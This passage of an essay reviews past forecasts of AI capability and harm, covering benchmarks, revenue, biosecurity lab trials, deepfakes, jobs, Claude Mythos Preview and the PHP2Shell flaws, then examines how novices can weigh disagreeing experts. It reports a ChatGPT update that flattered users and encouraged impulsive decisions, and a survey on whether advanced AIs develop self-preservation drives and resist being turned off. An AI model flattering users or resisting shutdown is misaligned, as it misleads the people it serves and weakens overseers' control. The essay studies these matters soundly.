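
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, 30% and it happened: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- Autonomy, 65% and it happened: (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The forecast about weapons of mass destruction did worse than that, and the one about autonomy did better. With the cybersecurity forecast, which scored 0.16, the average is about 0.26, roughly the same as answering "50%" every time. Three forecasts are too few to conclude that anyone forecasts badly, especially when one company decided all three outcomes.

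The forecasters' reasoning is more informative than their scores. A model met OpenAI's threshold for a "high" rating if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or helped someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters doubted that AI would invent anything new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that it would give non-experts meaningful help, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

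#### Revenue and public concern

The least accurate forecast was for revenue. The three companies ended 2025 with almost twice the forecast annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew nearly fivefold.

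Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is decent calibration. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so participants were overconfident in those forecasts.

Forecasters expected public concern to quadruple or more, but it rose by about 50%. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading political issue within the year.

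Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She pointed out that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underrating AI's test scores and overrating its usefulness. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid and dangerous AI progress. Its staff made similar errors. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and each did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than he had expected.

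In this sample, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year ahead about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

None of the eleven questions measured harm, though. Test scores and OpenAI's ratings concern what AI can do, revenue shows how much people pay for it, and the last question is about opinion. The survey shows that this worried group did not exaggerate AI's capability in 2025, but it can't show whether they exaggerate its harm.

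### Biology: faster on the test, slower in the laboratory

Biological weapons are among the most serious harms that people fear from AI, and researchers have collected forecasts of both AI's capabilities in this area and the harm it might cause. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters answer questions about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

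The institute asked forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Most thought it would happen after 2030. o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered and at least five years earlier than most expected. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had also underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks.

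The same people also forecast the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test.

AI has since passed the test, but a later survey did not show the expected fivefold rise in experts' risk estimates, from 0.3% to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The comparison is rough because the survey asked different people and its definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. People may have treated the test as a sign of real-world danger before AI passed it, and trusted it less afterwards.

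#### Four people out of 77

A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 examined whether AI models that do well on tests also help people do practical work. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on tasks that model the making of a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models, with certain safety filters switched off.

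Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry's team had asked their 77 forecasters to predict these figures before the results were in:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people would have finished with AI's help. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

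AI may have helped participants in the trial. Those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters' medians implied that AI would make success about 2.3 times as likely, which falls inside that range. So the trial refutes their belief that many novices would finish, but it does not rule out their belief that AI would help.

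The participants' records suggest why the models' good test scores did not carry over to lab work. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner in a lab may not know how to ask the kind of well-posed question that an expert receives on the Virology Capabilities Test.

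The result applies to the models of mid-2025. OpenAI's "high" rating suggests the opposite, but Epoch AI based its judgement that AI had met that standard on a later model. After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters expected that 7% of novices using AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts could prove too low, given how far people underestimated progress on the written test.

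### Warnings that outran events

Forecasts of broader social harm are seldom collected systematically or given probabilities. The surviving record is a collection of famous warnings, and people remember the failed ones partly because they were embarrassing. The cases below are therefore evidence of how warnings fail.

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The press described GPT-2 as "too dangerous" to release, but OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and gave no probability of harm.

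OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. The full model could write convincing text, since people in a Cornell University survey gave its output nearly 7 out of 10 for credibility. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. The 2019 warning identified a kind of misuse that later occurred, but it was early, and so far the harm has been milder than many people feared.

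#### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images made with AI) would overwhelm them. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Within days, someone used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary.

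That kind of trick remained rare. In December Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and the figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed. But independent research was consistent with Meta's report. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They also concluded that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

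The forecasters were right that AI could make convincing fakes, but they wrongly assumed that a shortage of fakes had been limiting political deception.

#### Jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated which jobs machines could technically do and left aside wages, regulation and politics, which also affect whether employers replace people. Many others quoted the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. Ten years later US unemployment was below 4%, which refutes that forecast but leaves the original estimate of technical feasibility largely untested.

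In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made the bolder prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

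Neither failure settles the current argument about jobs, which concerns far more capable systems. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so it is too early to call the warning a false alarm or a success.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a mixed case

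In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and claimed it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access to secure their own software first. This programme, called Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million of free use.

Sceptics suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about Mythos, responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50 on that".

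The most thorough public check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It divides Anthropic's claim into two parts, finding a weakness and building a working attack on it, because these are different skills.

Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had relied on tests that both models nearly completed, which could not show the difference between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a step up from earlier models,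 in a field that was already improving fast.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may be due to funding, because Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

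Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that releasing them widely would probably force everyone to repair software much faster. The second conclusion is a forecast of harm, and it went untested because Anthropic restricted access to the model. The quiet months after April are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if any criminal could have used it. GPT-5.5's uneventful release is not much better evidence, since GPT-5.5 was less capable of carrying out attacks.

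### The October 2026 scare over PHP

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, the foundation that maintains PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server. Many security specialists expected criminals to break into huge numbers of websites within days.

The flaws were more than ten years old. Whittaker (2026) explained in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several such bugs in 2024 and left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Then a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built attacks that worked. The earlier judgement that the bugs were harmless understated the risk because it depended on attackers lacking the skill to use them, which AI then supplied.

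The forecast of harm was less accurate. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet. A day later, dozens of experts told the reporter Jonathan Greig the same. His article, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), explained that most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions, because normal servers shuffle the locations of data in memory and an attacker has to guess where the data is. The company VulnCheck had found a way around this protection, which showed that it would not last.

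Some early reports of damage also proved unreliable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. By 26 October, a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had set up to be easy targets. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another security company, urged people to distinguish between many attempts, an attack that works on one particular server, and a mass attack that works on many different servers, which is what the industry had feared.

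A few real victims then began to appear. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed attacks using both flaws. The next day, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described at least six successful attacks seen by one security company. A second company alleged that Chinese hackers had broken into servers affiliated with the US government.

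Some harm did occur, but the predicted immediate wave of mass break-ins did not. Whittaker admitted that he had expected one. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The warnings overstated the speed and scale of the harm in the first ten days, but not what a skilled attacker could do. Unpatched servers could remain in danger for months.

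### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Whittaker partly credited the people who raised the alarm for the absence of a disaster. Calif had told the PHP Foundation about the flaws months before the public announcement, and the foundation had arranged for the biggest web hosts to repair their servers by then. If these repairs prevented a disaster, scoring the warning as a failure would penalize people for a warning that worked.

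Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader thinks a flaw is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous flaw leads to mass attacks within a month 60% of the time if nobody takes precautions, and 15% of the time if people do. A harmless flaw never leads to them. The month then passes without mass attacks.

| | Chance of a quiet month if dangerous | Likelihood ratio for "harmless" | Probability that the flaw was harmless |
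|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 40% | 1/0.40 = 2.5 | 71% |
| Precautions | 85% | 1/0.85 ≈ 1.2 | 54% |

A month without the predicted harm is decent evidence that a warning was wrong if nobody took precautions, but it is almost no evidence if people took good ones, because the harm would probably have been avoided whether or not the warning was right.

People who issue warnings can abuse this argument, because if they credit every avoided disaster to their warnings, no outcome can count against them. One test is to look at cases where people did not take the precautions. On 22 October a count by the company Censys, which Greig cited, found more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on vulnerable versions and only about one million on a repaired version. Mass attacks did not strike the 41 million either, and repairs made after the public warning can't explain why.

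The better explanations are that the flaws were hard to exploit and that the few teams with reliable attack programs kept them private as a precaution. Whittaker acknowledged that the difficulty was luck. He also credited the early repairs, plausibly, since they protected the hosts that attackers would most have wanted to reach. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria agreed about the luck, and hoped that the "hype" had at least won technical staff the support they needed to make urgent repairs. That would be a benefit of an exaggerated warning, but such warnings can also do harm. Japanese banks went offline during the scare, apparently as a precaution, and an industry that has prepared for a catastrophe that never came may respond more slowly to the next one.

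The same test counts against the claim that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 averted a disaster. OpenAI eventually lifted its restriction on the model's release, and no flood of fake news followed.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by saying in advance what they expect with and without precautions. The experts in the July 2025 biology study, for example, put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from evading their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies adopt those measures and no epidemic comes, the experts can fairly say they expected that, which they couldn't do if they had given only the first number.

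### Harms that few people forecast

Forecasters are scored only on the questions that somebody thought to ask. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users excessively and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI admitted that it had not specifically tested for this before launch. That October it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

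The figure shows that AI companies had acquired a very large responsibility for vulnerable people. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused anyone's distress, since people who are already suicidal may turn to it for help. People unusually concerned about AI's dangers wrote the AI Digest survey a few months before the flattery episode. It covered biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomous AI but had no question about users' mental health, so a participant could have won the contest without considering the subject.

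A few researchers had expected something like this. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published a long list of possible harms from language models, including people treating a chatbot as human and trusting it too much. The list helped readers think of the danger, but it gave no probabilities or dates, so they couldn't use it to judge how soon the harm would come or how widespread it would be.

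Omissions of this sort bias any review of past forecasts. Critics can quote a failed warning for years, but a harm that nobody warned about leaves no forecast to mark as too low. Reviews that only compare old warnings with their outcomes will therefore make people look more alarmist than they were.

### Whether forecasts of capability and harm err in different directions

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
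|---|---|---|---|
| AI will read scans better than radiologists within five to ten years, so training them should stop | 2016 | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed more | Harm overstated |
| GPT-2 could bring a wave of fake news and spam | February 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Harm overstated, mainly in timing |
| Deepfakes will swamp the 2024 elections | Early 2024 | Some deceptive cases, but a small share of misinformation | Harm overstated |
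| Median scores on five AI benchmarks | Around the end of 2024 | Four of five came in higher, two of them barely | Capability about right or understated |
| AI companies' revenue will reach $16 billion | Around the end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Adoption understated |
| AI will match top virologists on a test after 2030 | Before April 2025 | Matched by April 2025 | Capability understated |
| 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | 2025 | 5.2% | Practical help overstated |
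| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2025 | Period still running | Too early to score |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | April 2026 | Clear leap in exploiting, unclear in finding | Capability partly confirmed |
| Criminals will use the PHP flaws for mass attacks within days | October 2026 | A few confirmed attacks, no mass wave in the first ten days | Harm overstated in the short run |

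The table suggests that forecasts have more often been too late about when AI would pass a test, and too early about when a new ability would cause widespread damage. The evidence for the first pattern is better because it comes from whole sets of recorded forecasts. The evidence for the second comes mostly from famous cases, and of these only the laboratory trial had numbers recorded beforehand.

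A forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its risk at the same time. Suppose the true chance that AI acquires some dangerous ability this year is 90%, the chance that someone then tries to misuse it is 50%, and the chance that the defences fail is 20%. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9%. A forecaster who gives the ability only a 30% chance, but assumes harm will follow automatically, puts the chance of harm at 30%. Her estimate for the ability is a third of the true figure, while her estimate for harm is more than three times the true figure. In the deepfake and PHP cases, people got the ability right but gave too little thought to the later steps.

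The pattern has exceptions. Cotra and the AI Futures staff, who all did well in the survey, expected scores on some benchmarks to rise faster than they did. AI revenue grew much faster than expected, which counts against the idea that society always adopts AI slowly. If businesses can adopt a new model within months, criminals may be able to as well.

The overstated harms in the table, such as swamping an election, emptying a profession or breaking into millions of websites, all require people to use AI successfully many times, and each failure reduces the damage. An engineered epidemic might need only one success, so a record of false alarms about the other harms is poor evidence about this kind of risk. The largest forecasts of such single-success harms, including LEAP's estimates for 2030 and 2100, cannot be checked yet.

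## Deciding who counts as an expert

Past forecasts show how well groups predicted, but readers often have to weigh the views of two individuals who disagree, such as LeCun and Hubinger. They have to do this even if they cannot follow the technical arguments.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. He defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out true answers to new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the leading opinions thoroughly but may be wrong about the main question. LeCun and Hubinger could both be experts in the weaker sense.

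Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against their rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments that a novice cannot check

Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, Goldman's term for claims that only specialists can tell are true or false. A novice can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge any of the answers. Goldman warns that this method is delicate, because trained debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

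The method also requires experts to respond to each other, which newspaper readers seldom see. LeCun and Krystal Jackson gave rival explanations of the attack on Hugging Face to different news outlets. A reader of both articles saw neither respond to the other, and so could not tell which would have run out of answers.

### Counting the experts on each side

Counting heads seems safer, but it works only if the heads are partly independent. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose expert X asserts a claim, and X's word has a ratio of 3. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that 3 by another ratio:

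P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. If Y reached the same view through separate work of equal quality, the second ratio is also 3 and the combined ratio is 9. Starting from even odds, X and one follower, or a thousand, raise the novice's confidence to 75%, while X and one independent expert raise it to 90%.

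An expert who agrees with another adds evidence, even without working in complete isolation from them, if they studied the other's reasons, looked for flaws and would have objected on finding one. The novice therefore needs to know how each person came to agree.

Public statements about AI rarely show whether the people behind them reached their views independently. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that the world should give preventing human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Some signatories had worked on the question for years, and others may have relied on colleagues they respected. Sceptics who trained in the same research tradition or work for the same firm may not have reached their views independently either. Goldman thinks people in one field very often share influences, and concludes that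 a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but holds that followers can sometimes add weight to a leader's view. If a follower chose a leader carefully from several candidates, the choice is itself some evidence that the leader is reliable. For example, if an engineer has worked under several safety researchers and now defers to one of them, a novice has evidence of that researcher's reliability that a stranger's signature wouldn't provide.

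### What a credential certifies

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement among experts. Established members of a field certify newcomers who they believe have mastered its methods and the facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as good as the knowledge of the people who grant it. Goldman points to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but had demonstrated much less expertise.

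A doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, is good evidence that its holder can train models and understand research about them. Examiners could check those skills, but not the candidate's judgement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2031, because nobody knows the answer. Similarly, the Turing Award for work on neural networks was given for research that had already proved its value, not for the winners' opinions about the future.

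A job at a leading AI company is a different kind of credential because it can give someone access to evidence that outsiders lack. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses, whose credibility a juror can test by asking whether they were at the scene and could see clearly. An employee may have watched an unreleased model misbehave when outside professors could not. But an accountant at Anthropic and an engineer who tests its models both work there, so it helps to ask which model an employee worked on, when, and whether she saw the test herself or heard about it from someone else.

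The last two kinds of evidence on Goldman's list, interests and track records, do not depend on anyone's approval. On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may fund more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify caution. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because everyone may later be able to check an answer that only specialists can work out today. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

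### Several subjects inside one debate

"AI expert" is too broad a label for most of these judgements. A forecast of harm from AI usually combines questions that belong to different fields:

| Question | Competence it needs |
|---|---|
| What will AI models be able to do in two years? | Building and testing models |
| Could attackers use those abilities against real, defended systems? | Computer security |
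| Could a beginner with AI's help make a dangerous virus? | Biology, including practical laboratory work |
| Will employers replace staff with AI? | Labour economics |
| How likely is the harm by a given date? | Forecasting |

In the earlier invented example, the chance of harm was 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9%. An engineer who builds models may be well placed to estimate the 90% chance that a system gains a dangerous ability. But the 50% chance that someone tries to misuse it depends on criminals and governments, and the 20% chance that the defences fail is best estimated by the people who run those defences. If the engineer guesses 80% instead of 20% for the last step, the estimate of harm rises from 9% to 36%, and nothing in the engineer's training would help them notice the mistake.

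Several of the failed forecasts fit this description. Hinton's advice to hospitals depended on what radiologists do besides reading images, which was outside his field. The virologists who overestimated the beginners in the laboratory trial may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone new to it. The question was as much about beginners as about viruses, so someone who teaches first-year laboratory classes might have predicted the results better. But experts in the right field can also be wrong, since the people who expected mass attacks through the PHP flaws were often security specialists.

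The table lists forecasting as a separate skill because knowing a subject is different from being able to put accurate probabilities on its future. Superforecasters have shown they can do the latter, but mostly on questions unlike those about near-term AI risk.

### Epistemic trespassing

Nathan Ballantyne calls experts who pass judgement on questions outside their competence "epistemic trespassers" (*Epistemic Trespassing*, 2019). His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested the treatment and did not find these benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. His fame helped the idea spread, as did vitamin manufacturers, who paid for his campaign.

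According to Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A person can have one without the other. An independent security researcher may know how to test a model but have no access to the one in dispute. A company's chief executive may read every internal test result but not know enough biology to judge whether a score on a virus test matters. Either can sound authoritative because each meets one of the two requirements.

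Experts find it hard to avoid trespassing when a question needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. His example is what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is another hybridized question. He thinks experts can respectably respond in two ways, by learning the other field or by giving confident answers only about the part they know.

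Experts can also make conditional forecasts. Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment combined a forecast about AI models, which his company builds, with one about employers. He could stay closer to his own field by forecasting which office tasks AI will be able to do by 2030, and then saying that unemployment could rise as much as he fears if employers adopt it as quickly as some economists expect. That version is less quotable, but readers would know which part to check with an economist.

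#### Excuses for trespassing

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence already settles the question, or the trespasser's skills carry over to the other field. He thinks each defence is sometimes sound, but that trespassers can rarely use it.

Both camps in the AI debate use the first. An engineer who dismisses research on AI safety as science fiction is claiming that the field has nothing to teach him. He could be right, and Ballantyne feels free to ignore astrologers. But people are often too quick to dismiss work they don't do, and showing that a field is worthless takes some knowledge of it. The same applies to a safety researcher who dismisses economists' findings about how slowly firms adopt technology by arguing that sufficiently advanced AI will change all the rules.

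The second defence is weak wherever informed people are still arguing, since conclusive evidence would normally have ended the argument. On the third, Ballantyne cites experiments on how people transfer what they have learned. In one, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had first heard how water bends light adjusted faster. The lesson carried over because the same principle governed both tasks. Experts who move between fields often have no such shared principle, and psychological research suggests that many of them wrongly believe their skills have transferred.

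If Ballantyne is right, almost nobody should be very confident about whether AI will cause human extinction, because almost nobody has mastered all the fields involved. That counts against Huang's forecast of 0%, and equally against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. This doesn't mean the probability is low, because a person who admits to knowing little about the later steps has no more reason to assume they will go well than badly.

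#### Who owns the question

Ballantyne's approach requires deciding which field a question belongs to. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that he never explains who makes that decision and that he neglects the possible benefits of outsiders' contributions. The objection is especially strong for AI risk, a young subject that computer scientists, philosophers, security specialists and economists all claim. Counting only people who already work on AI safety as experts would rule out their critics by definition, while limiting the group to people who build AI systems would rule out many of those who warn about them.

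Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, offer a more usable standard. They think that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. By this standard, a computer scientist who discusses engineered viruses deserves more trust if he addresses the results of laboratory trials than if he never mentions them, whichever conclusion he reaches.

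### What AI experts know about AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether people skilled at AI also know the arguments about its dangers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning or AI safety. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical ideas, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety.

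The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. Respondents in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and respondents in the first cluster wanted it sooner than those in the second.

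| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

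The safety researchers stand out on the first two statements and much less on the third. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered, so one more respondent could have changed the averages noticeably.

Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' attention. But a journalist could quote the same person either as a sceptic or as someone who is worried.

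#### Familiarity and concern

Many of the experts did not know basic ideas from the safety literature. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

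Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The difference was sharper for a second idea, scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about a quarter of the sample knew it, so the 15% represents three or four people.

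Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data are consistent with this but do not establish it. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find its premises implausible. Knowing the vocabulary is expertise in Goldman's weaker sense. It shows that a person has followed the debate, but not that they have reached the right answer.

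Field also ran a small experiment that bears on his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a good introduction to have some effect, although reading for less than five minutes is a weak test.

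Both sides had gaps in their knowledge. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and so were the safety researchers, especially with its harder ideas. A sceptical engineer and a worried safety researcher may therefore each be unfamiliar with part of the other's field.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and people who choose safety research may have been worried about AI before they began.

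### How people pick their experts

Goldman describes what a careful novice could do. Most people are less systematic. In an experiment on three older controversies, participants judged a scientist's expertise partly by whether they liked his conclusion.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and classified them by their values. Hierarchical individualists respect rank and authority and want people to look after themselves. Egalitarian communitarians want fewer differences of rank and more collective responsibility. The researchers asked participants to imagine a friend who was planning to read a book on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

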